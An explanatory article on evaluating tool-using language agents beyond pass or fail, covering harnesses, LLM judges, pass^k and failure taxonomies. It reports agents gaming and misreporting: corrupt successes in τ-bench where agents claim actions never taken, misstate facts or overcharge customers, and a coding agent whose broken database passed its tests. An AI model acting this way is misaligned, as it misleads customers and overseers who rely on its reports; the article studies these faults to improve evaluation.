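# Evaluating tool-using language agents on more than pass or fail

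## What is a tool-using agent, and how is its work scored?

A tool-using language agent is a system in which a large language model carries out a task by calling other software. The model only turns text into more text, so a program around it offers a set of tools, which are functions the model can request by name, such as a web search, a file reader, a command line or a booking system. Companies use these agents to repair code, research questions and handle customer requests. Researchers usually measure how good an agent is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, and counting how many tasks it completes.

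### The agent loop

Most agents follow the same basic procedure, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, then sends it to the model. If the model's response contains a tool call, the program runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no tool call. That message may be an answer, a report of work done or a question.

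The model stops by writing a message instead of a tool call, and nothing in the basic loop checks that the task is finished. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this loop for agents that search for information. At each step, the model chooses to retrieve something, reason, call another tool or stop. Each result goes into a working memory, and the system writes its answer from what that memory holds at the end. The definition also sets a maximum number of steps, so the loop ends even if the model never chooses to stop.

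An invented example shows the loop at work. A user wants to know in what year a town bridge reopened after a long closure, and what the repair cost. The agent has a search tool, which returns page titles with short extracts, and a read tool, which returns the full text of one page. The user asks for a source for each fact and allows at most ten tool calls. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, and a run on the bridge task might go like this:

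| Call | Tool and input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "town bridge reopened" | Five pages, among them a council notice |
| 2 | Read: the council notice | The bridge reopened to traffic in 2019 |
| 3 | Search: "town bridge repair cost" | Four pages, among them the council's accounts |
| 4 | Read: the council's accounts | The repair cost €4.2 million |

The model then writes that the bridge reopened in 2019, citing the notice, and that the repair cost €4.2 million, citing the accounts. This message contains no tool call, so the run ends, with six calls unused.

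### The harness

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes that a system must meet four conditions to count as one. It must run the loop, give the model tools, manage what text the model sees, and have at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The ten-call limit on the bridge task is such a control if the harness counts the calls and refuses the eleventh, but not if the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, which the agent can disobey.

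Managing the text matters because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can handle at once. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items. In a much longer search for the bridge's history, this could remove the council notice from the context before the model wrote its answer. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists permissions, retries and timeouts among the smaller things the harness controls that can determine a run's outcome.

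A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured how much the harness contributes by running five openly available models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each (8,025 runs), with the same context window and time limit throughout. The harness and how well it suited the particular model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. No harness was best for every model and task. The share could well differ elsewhere, since the models were of moderate size and the tasks all medical, but it is large enough that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office and professional work, recommends reading scores alongside the harness, the tools and the resource budget.

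The survey also distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which is the software that sets up the tasks, records the runs and checks the results.

### The trajectory

The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in a run is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a formula:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

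C₁ is the initial prompt, G is what the model generates at a step, R is what the tools return, and ⊕ joins one piece of text to the next. In the bridge run, G₁ is the request for the first search and R₁ is the list of five pages. The formula assumes that the harness only adds to the history. When a harness shortens the history, as Codex does, the full record differs from the text in the model's context, and explaining the run requires both.

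*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the observation that comes back. The reasoning is the least dependable of these as evidence. A Codex record can store it as a short plain-text summary plus an encrypted part that outside readers cannot open, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. For that reason, *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores only what an agent visibly searched for, fetched and cited.

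### Three ways to score a run

The simplest method compares the agent's answer with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers wrote beforehand. For the bridge, the reference would be "2019" and "€4.2 million", and a few lines of code can look for both in the final message. Matching them reliably is harder. A rule that requires the exact string fails an agent that writes "4,200,000 euros". A looser rule that passes any message containing the reference also passes "the bridge did not reopen in 2019" and a message listing every year from 2010 to 2025. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn benchmark makers against both loopholes and report that faulty string matching led WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, to overestimate agents' performance by 5.2%.

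Strict matching can reject a correct answer because it was rounded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference was "96.124991…". This was one of several faults in a test of whether agents could reproduce published research results. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the test, then 95% after corrections to the test and a change to a less restrictive harness.

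When a task requires the agent to change something, a scorer can inspect the result. If the user had asked the agent to add the year and the cost to a database of local bridges, the scorer would compare the bridge's row after the run with the correct row. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, checks the final database in this way. The agent can take any route, so the scorer doesn't have to account for every sensible sequence of calls.

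A check of the final state has to look beyond the intended change, since an agent might fill in the right row and overwrite the one below it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, whose checks reject missing, wrong and extra changes alike. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

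V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

One failed check therefore fails the run. These checks can fail a successful run if their makers overlooked a legitimate end state, and Zhu and colleagues advise listing every state a successful agent could reach.

The remaining method uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels another model's run. *UniACE* (2026) includes a typical judge prompt, for a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The judge receives the task, the agent's output and one or more reference answers. It returns 1 if the output fully matches a reference in meaning and detail and 0 if it does not, with a short reason. Such a judge should accept "4,200,000 euros". With other instructions, it can also assess things that have no reference string, such as whether the council's accounts support the figure in the answer.

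For that last question, the judge needs the text of the accounts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an ordinary judge works only from the material someone supplies, and describes a newer kind of judge that is itself an agent and can fetch missing evidence before it decides. Flynt reports what can happen when evidence is missing. Two LLM judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the record of tool calls showed that the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

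Judges also err more with some agents than with others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested LLM judges on 1,106 expert-labelled runs by four web agents. The judges were more likely to accept a failed run when it came from a stronger agent. They also accepted 23% to 26% of failed runs on tasks that at least one other agent had solved, compared with 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved. The agents tested succeeded on only 17% to 33% of tasks, and today's agents are far more capable, so the exact rates may not carry over. The higher error rate with stronger agents is still a reason to recheck a judge whenever the agent being tested improves.

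### Checking the scorer

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label some of the same runs. Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If a judge and a person each pass 80% of runs, they would agree on 68% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69.

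*AgencyBench* (2026) scores checkable tasks with fixed rules and uses LLM judges for qualities such as how a game looks. It reports a kappa of 0.93 between its judges and human raters, which is very high agreement, though it was measured on 50 tasks.

Some scorers give each run a number, such as an estimated probability that the run contains a fault, and let the user choose the cut-off. These scorers are usually evaluated by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen faulty run above a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 1 means every faulty run ranks above every sound one, and random guessing would score 0.5.

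### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs that pass the task's final check. It varies when the same benchmark is repeated, because a model normally picks its words partly at random and small early differences can lead to very different runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, harness and randomness setting. The gap between the highest and lowest success rates for the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. If a new agent beats an old one by two or three points when each task is run only once, the difference may be due to chance.

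Repeated runs also allow two further measures. The chance that at least one of k runs passes is pass@k, and the chance that all k pass is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, where people need the agent to succeed every time. If each run of the bridge task passes independently with probability 0.8, then

pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 0.41

A user who can run this agent four times and recognise a correct answer will almost always get one. If four users each ask once, there is a 41% chance that all of them get a correct answer.

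In practice nobody knows the true probability and researchers have to estimate it. If c of n runs passed, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose eight of ten runs on the bridge task passed. Of the 210 ways to choose four runs, 70 contain only passes, which puts pass^4 at 0.33. Every choice of four includes at least one pass, because only two runs failed, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fourth power would give 0.41, but that shortcut comes out too high on average when the number of runs is small.

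For a whole benchmark, researchers compute these figures for each task and then average them. Averaging first can give a very different result. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks twenty times, and Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 66.5%. If it had passed every task with that same probability, it would have had about a 0.03% chance of passing any given task all twenty times. It actually did so on 47.5% of the tasks, because its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do reliably. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, had a success rate of 51.7%. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% on all twenty runs, so for most tasks its result varied from run to run.

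### What a pass or fail discards

All of these figures start from one pass or fail per run. The trajectory of the bridge run, together with the harness's log of times and token counts, also contains:

- the wording of each search, the pages it returned, and the pages the agent never opened
- the text of the pages it read, against which a checker can compare both facts and both citations
- any error a tool returned, and what the agent did next
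- changes to files or databases along the way, including those the agent later reversed
- the agent's written reasoning, where the harness records it
- the full final message, with any claims beyond the year and the cost and anything the agent reported about its own work
- the number of tool calls, measured against the limit of ten, and the tokens, time and money the run used
- how the run ended, whether with a final message from the model or with the harness cutting it off

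## Why can the same success rate hide different faults?

Imagine two research agents, A and B, that each attempt 100 tasks like the bridge question. A run passes only if every fact is right and has a source that supports it, and if the agent finishes within its budget. Both agents pass 60 runs. A reviewer reads the 40 failed trajectories of each agent and gives every failed run one label:

| Fault | Agent A | Agent B |
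|---|---|---|
| Wrong retrieval | 25 | 5 |
| Unsupported claim | 5 | 5 |
| Missing citation | 2 | 20 |
| Budget overrun | 3 | 6 |
| Never finished | 5 | 4 |
| All failures | 40 | 40 |

Wrong retrieval means the agent found or read the wrong evidence. An unsupported claim is a statement that nothing the agent retrieved or received supports. A citation is missing when a statement needs a source but doesn't cite one, whether or not the statement is true. In an overrun, the agent finishes but exceeds its budget. A run counts as never finished if the agent was still working when the harness stopped it.

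Suppose a better search tool fixes 80% of the runs that failed on retrieval. Agent A rises from 60 passes to 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80, while Agent B rises only to 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 64. An equally effective repair for missing citations would take B to 76 and leave A below 62. A team that knows only the success rate cannot tell which repair to build first.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5 on the airline tasks of τ-bench, where an agent has to follow an airline's written policy while serving a simulated customer. But on 13 tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. That figure is rough because it comes from an LLM judge and only 13 tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline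 choosing between the two models.

Failures also differ in how much damage they do. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both score zero.

### Masking

The totals of 80 and 64 are upper bounds, provided that the new search tool affects only the retrieval failures. A run that fails during the search may also have a later fault that the search failure hides. If an agent never opens the council's accounts, it has no repair cost to cite, and nobody can tell whether it would have cited one. With better search, it could find the €4.2 million and still fail because it leaves out the citation.

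The real gain from a repair is therefore

gain = n × r × (1 − m)

where n is the number of runs with the fault, r is the share of them that the repair fixes, and m is the share of fixed runs that then fail for another reason. Nobody knows m before making the repair, but the remaining runs offer a first guess. Of A's 75 runs without a retrieval failure, 15 failed, which is 20%. If the 20 fixed runs fail at that rate, 4 of them are lost and A reaches 76. For B the rate is 35 out of 95, or 37%, so 4 fixed runs add about 2.5 passes. Even these estimates may be too high, because a task that defeats the search tool is probably harder in other ways too. (A better search tool could also shorten runs and prevent some overruns, which would push the gain up.)

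In March 2026, Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, published results for τ-Knowledge, whose tasks require an agent to find the relevant rules in a large store of company documents before acting on them. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. When Sierra gave agents the relevant documents directly, the highest pass rate was still only about 40%, so roughly 60 runs in 100 failed with the right evidence already in the agent's context. A reviewer who had labelled the original failures "wrong retrieval" wherever the agent missed a document would have greatly overestimated how many of them better search could fix.

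### The same problem in training

Developers also use pass or fail to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each run a reward, and training makes the steps of high-scoring runs more likely and those of low-scoring runs less likely. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, A and B both produce 60 ones and 40 zeros. These rewards don't show that one agent's fault is in searching and the other's is in citing.

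One widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It compares several attempts at the same task and, as *My FAULT* (2026) explains, applies each run's result to every step in that run. The result is the run's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of four runs on the bridge task pass, each passing run has an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed run has −1.73. If the failed run found both of the right pages but then copied the year wrongly, its two good searches receive −1.73, the same as the copying error. If all four runs fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal, however different the four faults were.

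*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how training can reinforce pointless steps that happen to occur in passing runs and suppress useful steps in failed ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works through the algebra for an agent that recovers from a tool error. In a group with both passing and failing runs, the recovery always receives negative credit if the final answer is wrong, even if the recovery worked.

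Some of this averages out over thousands of runs, since a useful step should appear more often in passing runs than in failing ones. *TRIAGE* (2026) argues that averaging works badly for exploration, such as reading code before editing it, because agents explore in both. All four papers propose their own training methods, which gives them a reason to stress the defect, but the arithmetic behind it is still correct. *My FAULT* warns that scoring individual steps also carries a risk, because models can learn to exploit a learned step reward, and its own method keeps the final outcome as the trusted signal.

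### Faults in passing runs

The 60 passing runs may also have faults. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, but the new version had stopped storing data. It still passed its tests because the test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each expected answer.

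For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes written by agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to code that broke something else or did not solve the reported problem. The rejection figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, which METR measured by mixing in human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

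*AgentLens* (2026) examined how agents worked in 1,136 coding runs that passed. It rated 20.2% of the runs as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as lucky. In the lucky runs, a weak process happened to end in a change that passed.

The process matters more directly when an agent deals with customers, because the agent can break a required rule or misinform the user and still pass the final check by leaving the right record in the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such a run a corrupt success.

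### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find corrupt successes. It divides an agent's actions into three kinds. The agent reads when it looks something up, writes when it changes a record, and communicates when it sends the user a message. Comparing databases can detect only the writes.

The method then compares these actions with one another and with the information the agent had from the policy, its tools and the conversation so far. It relies mainly on four consistency checks. The examples below adapt one from the paper, in which a customer with a $200 ticket wants to fly two days later. Under the policy, changes are free within 24 hours of booking and cost $50 after that. This customer booked last week.

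| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | The agent's statements with the tool results | The agent says the ticket cost $150 |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the rules with the policy | The agent says that all changes are free |
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | The agent changes the date without charging the $50 |
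| Execution consistency | The agent's account of its actions with its tool calls | The agent says it has changed the date but never called the tool |

(A report like the one in the last row is a false success if the run fails and the agent presents it as done.)

These checks make up procedural integrity, one of four axes. The utility axis is the benchmark's own pass or fail result. Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, including calls that served no purpose. Interaction quality covers how many messages the customer had to write, how long the agent's replies were, and whether the agent respected the customer's wishes, answered every question, kept a proper tone and protected personal data.

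A gating rule then decides which passes count:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is 1 if the run passed the benchmark's check and 0 if it did not. The next four terms are the checks for policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness. The last two show whether the agent followed the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each of these terms is 1 if the run had no violation and 0 if it did, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail. The formula leaves out tone, identity and personal data because every model in the experiment had a perfect score on them.

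### Results on τ-bench

Cao and colleagues applied the method to the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, running each task four times with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. GPT-5 also judged the checks that require understanding language, using the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Success rate after gating | Share of successes that were corrupt | pass^4 | pass^4 after gating |
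|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail | Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail | Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline | Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline | Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. On the retail tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi, but gating reversed their order. Pass^4 falls more steeply than the success rate because one corrupt run out of four is enough to fail a task. For GPT-5 on retail, pass^4 dropped from 0.58 to 0.24.

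The authors then read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged. The kinds of violation differed from model to model:

| Share of violations | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Policy faithfulness | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Data faithfulness | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Execution consistency | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Customer's wishes or questions | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

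Kimi mostly misstated or broke rules. Mistral often got facts wrong, such as prices and flight details, so a program that checks the figures in an agent's messages against the tool results would probably help Mistral more than GPT-5. The percentages for GPT-5 come from only 37 violations, and its two largest categories differ by two cases, so its profile is the least certain of the three.

Individual cases show more clearly the harm a corrupt success can do. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account and found a regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing a Gold member. The database had not changed, so the run passed. Mistral told another customer that an upgrade would cost $69, obtained consent, and charged $209. Kimi booked the correct flights for a third customer but gave one flight's departure time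 as 5 p.m. when the tool result showed 11 p.m.

Other violations are minor. In one flagged run, Kimi said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified but did not mention that customers can still upgrade the cabin. The gate cancels that pass just as it cancels the one with the $209 charge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. Until then, a figure such as 78% shows how often Mistral did something wrong in a passing run but gives little indication of how serious it was.

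### How reliable are the labels?

A language model decided which runs were corrupt, so many of the labels could be wrong. People checked a random sample of 150 of its judgements and confirmed 89.3%. They also read every successful airline run it had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124 of 131. Removing the seven rejected cases lowers the corrupt share of GPT-5's airline successes from 27% to 25% and Mistral's from just under 80% to 75%, so false alarms do not explain the result.

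Missed violations are harder to rule out. The complete reading covered only passes that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many corrupt runs the judge missed, and the true shares may be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it judged them more leniently, its lead over the other two models is partly an artefact, and rereading the flagged cases would not reveal that.

Some of the confirmed violations were not the agent's fault. In one airline run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered to book a new flight instead. The simulated customer agreed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking, and the judge recorded a broken promise. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the database check would have failed the run because it expected no changes. The agent did commit a real violation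 earlier in the run, when it tried to transfer the customer against her explicit wishes. Four of Mistral's 14 execution violations also came from how the simulation ended.

Some failures may also come from ambiguity in the airline policy itself. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) reviewed the policy clause by clause and compared the results with runs by the same three models. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a passage with more than one defensible reading. One clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that the customer had to change or cancel first, but the reference solution for two tasks issued the certificate without any change. All twelve runs failed on one of those two tasks.

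These ambiguities hurt GPT-5 the most. It passed 32.1% of its runs on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the others, while the gap for each of the other models was about five points. A later release, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the policy text unchanged. Two of the revised tasks now require opposite answers to the same unresolved question.

Kirgis and colleagues counted more kinds of flaw, such as wrong reference answers and database errors, and found problems in 25 of 50 airline tasks. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The method accounts for part of that rise, because the reviewers looked for flaws in failed runs, and removing tasks that agents fail raises the average. A separate audit by Amazon matched theirs on 41 of the 50 tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version on a Princeton leaderboard, keeps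 only 26 tasks.

However, flaws in the airline tasks cannot explain most of the corrupt successes. Cao found no retail task whose score depended on an ambiguous rule, because the retail tools block the disputed actions. Yet the corrupt share on retail was about the same as on airline for GPT-5 and Mistral, and higher for Kimi. Many of the violations are also clear without interpreting the policy. The run with the false Gold membership belongs to one of the seven ambiguous tasks, but the agent's note contradicted the account record under any reading of the compensation rules. A weakness of this argument is that the authors read every flagged pass for airline but only a sample for retail.

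### The case for keeping pass or fail

According to Anthropic's guide, checking the final outcome with code is fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and engineers can easily find out why a run failed. Agents also regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee, and these would fail a test that requires certain tool calls in a certain order. Anthropic therefore advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

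That is good advice for tasks where any route will do, such as finding the council's accounts, where it doesn't matter which search led to them. It is a weaker objection to Procedure-Aware Evaluation than it first appears, because the method lets the agent make calls in any order as long as it follows the policy and tells the customer the truth. The objection applies more directly to *AgentLens*, which compares runs with known good routes and needs a separate category for unusual but sound routes to avoid confusing them with lucky passes.

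A final check is only as objective as the person who wrote it, and code repeats that person's mistakes every time it runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer asked for the total cost of two remaining flights, priced at $402 and $306. The agent answered $708 and left the database in the correct state, but the run failed because the check required "1628" in the reply.

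Success can be hard to judge even without such a mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and gave the customer a better solution than the reference one. The customer and the airline might disagree about whether that was a success.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the more general objection that succeeding by an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability. They argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a shortcut may stop working after a small change to the task or the harness. For example, the database that stored nothing would have failed with its first real user.

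They also answer the complaint that reading trajectories is expensive and brings in a second fallible model. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is easier than carrying out the task, and that a judge needs to read each record only a few times. Their data support a more modest claim, that such a judge is useful for choosing which runs a person should read but less suitable for giving the final verdict alone. When GPT-5 searched for flawed airline tasks, it found 23 of the 25 that human reviewers had identified, but it flagged another 12 that the reviewers considered sound.

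Anthropic uses both approaches. It recommends grading with code wherever possible, but it does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Reading transcripts can remain necessary even as models improve. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. On one coding benchmark, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

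## How are agent failures sorted into categories?

A reviewer often finds several faults in a failed trajectory. Before counting failures across many runs, the reviewer has to choose a taxonomy, a set of failure categories that each have a name and a rule for deciding whether a run shows that fault. Researchers have not settled on a single taxonomy, and the same run can get different labels under different ones.

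A failed version of the bridge run shows how much the rules matter. The user wants the same two facts as before, with a source for each and at most ten tool calls:

| Call | Tool and input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "town bridge reopened" | Five pages, among them a council notice |
| 2 | Read: the council notice | The bridge reopened to traffic in 2019 |
| 3 | Search: "town bridge repair cost" | Four pages, among them the council's accounts and a 2017 newspaper article |
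| 4 | Read: the council's accounts | Error: the page timed out |
| 5 | Read: the newspaper article | The council expects the repair to cost €3.1 million |

The model then writes that the bridge reopened in 2019, citing the notice, and that the repair cost €3.1 million, citing nothing. The run fails because the repair actually cost €4.2 million and the figure has no source. Different rules give this run different labels:

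| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Name the visible symptom | Wrong answer |
| Name the cause | Wrong retrieval |
| Give every label that applies | Tool error, wrong retrieval, unsupported claim, missing citation |
| Give only the first fault | Tool error |
| Give only the most harmful fault | Unsupported claim |
| Check a fixed list that starts with citations | Missing citation |
| Name the component at fault | The read tool, or the harness for not retrying, or the agent for giving up |
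| Label only what the record proves, when the harness saved nothing but the final message | Missing citation, with the rest unresolved |

### Symptom or cause

Reviewers can see a symptom in the record but have to infer its cause. Symptoms are therefore easier to label consistently, though they are less useful for deciding what to repair. For example, the wrong cost in the bridge answer could have come from the timeout, the agent's decision not to retry the accounts with six calls left, or its treating a forecast as a final bill.

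*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) labels the symptom and the cause of each failed run separately. It first records the symptom, such as a failed tool call, or a correct tool result followed by a wrong answer. It then traces the failure to the earliest point at which the agent's work went wrong. The bridge run has the symptom of a failed tool call. If the agent had opened the accounts on a second try and then copied the figure wrongly, the run would still have that symptom, but the cause would be different.

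Sometimes the label depends on a behaviour's effect as well as the behaviour itself. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models discuss a question over several rounds. When a group's answer drifts between rounds, they call it a consensus failure if the drift makes the group's agreement unstable, and a recovery failure if it pulls the group away from a correction it already had.

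### One label or several

*ToolFailBench* (2026) gives each run one label, so each failure counts once and the shares add up to 100%. On tasks that need a tool, it distinguishes models that skip the tool, ignore the data it returns, or add invented data to the answer. A model can ignore the returned data and invent other data in the same response, so when two labels fit, there must be a rule for choosing between them.

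Allowing several labels per run preserves more information, but a common fault is not necessarily a common cause of failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that had reached the right answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so they do little to explain why some debates failed. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones, a difference that can't be seen from the failed debates alone.

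### Choosing among several faults

If a run can have only one label, the reviewer needs a rule for choosing it. Agents often repair early mistakes, so labelling the first fault is simple but can mislead. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, warn that it can overemphasise minor mistakes and miss the critical one. They choose the fault whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. *AgentRx* (2026) gives one label, to the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, and uses a checklist for ambiguous cases.

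Finding the single step whose correction would have made a failed run succeed can be difficult, and some runs may have no such step because one fault can mask another.

Another option is to label the most harmful fault, which depends on who will use the answer. A journalist about to print the repair cost would care more about the false figure than about the missing source.

The easiest rule to automate is a fixed order of priority, in which a program checks the categories one by one and assigns the first that fits, but the results then partly reflect the order of the list. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) used such a rule to study tool use in Polish by language models compressed to different degrees. One of the three models, PLLuM, had 22 to 25 failures per setting, of which at most 9 in any setting had signs of only one category. In the most compressed version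 of another model, 35 of 46 failures had signs of more than one category. The paper therefore bases its conclusions about the most compressed models on the cost of their runs rather than on the categories.

### Agent, harness, tool or test

A run can fail through no fault of the agent. *AgentRx* has separate labels for a request that no available tool can carry out and for a system failure, such as a service that the agent cannot reach. The timeout in the bridge run fits the second label. However, the agent could have tried again, and a harness with automatic retries might have kept the agent from seeing the timeout at all. A label that names only one component therefore leaves out some of the possible repairs.

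A run can also fail because the test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found problems in half of τ-bench's airline tasks. A taxonomy needs a label for faulty tests so that reviewers don't attribute such failures to agent errors that never happened.

### Unclear cases

Some trajectories do not contain enough evidence for any specific label. A residual category such as "other" or "unresolved" keeps reviewers from guessing. If many trajectories end up there, that is a sign that the categories or the records are inadequate. Pitre and colleagues leave evidence unassigned when it fits no category, then look for clusters in the unassigned evidence that might justify a new category.

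In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a language model writes a report on every failed task. It has to separate confirmed errors from suspected causes and cite the file and field that support each claim. For the bridge run, the timeout and the missing source would be confirmed errors. The agent may also have mistaken the forecast for the final cost, but that would be only a suspected cause.

A residual category can also swallow cases that should be easy. Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used a program to label failures on questions about company finances. They ran two models, each as a single agent and in a workflow that can return to earlier subtasks, with 70 runs per setting:

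| Setting | Failed runs | Labelled "other / unresolved" | Runs that used up the budget | Failures labelled as budget exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single agent | 54 | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, workflow | 58 | 56 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus, single agent | 69 | 38 | 35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus, workflow | 68 | 68 | 58 | 0 |

In the last setting only two runs succeeded, so at least 56 of the failed runs had used up their tool calls. The program put all of them under "other / unresolved", although counting their calls would have identified them. The paper warns that no person validated these labels, and it does not use them to rank the workflows.

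### Four published schemes

Gharzeddine and Saab also define the categories a human reviewer would use. Each failed run gets one primary label, for the "earliest dominant cause" that prevented completion. The first three categories follow the stages of research: failing to retrieve the needed source, retrieving it but relying on the wrong part, and combining correct evidence wrongly. The other five are running out of budget before answering, repeating steps without progress, choosing unsuitable actions, following a badly designed workflow, and "other / unresolved". Under this scheme the bridge run is a retrieval miss, because the agent never received the text of the accounts.

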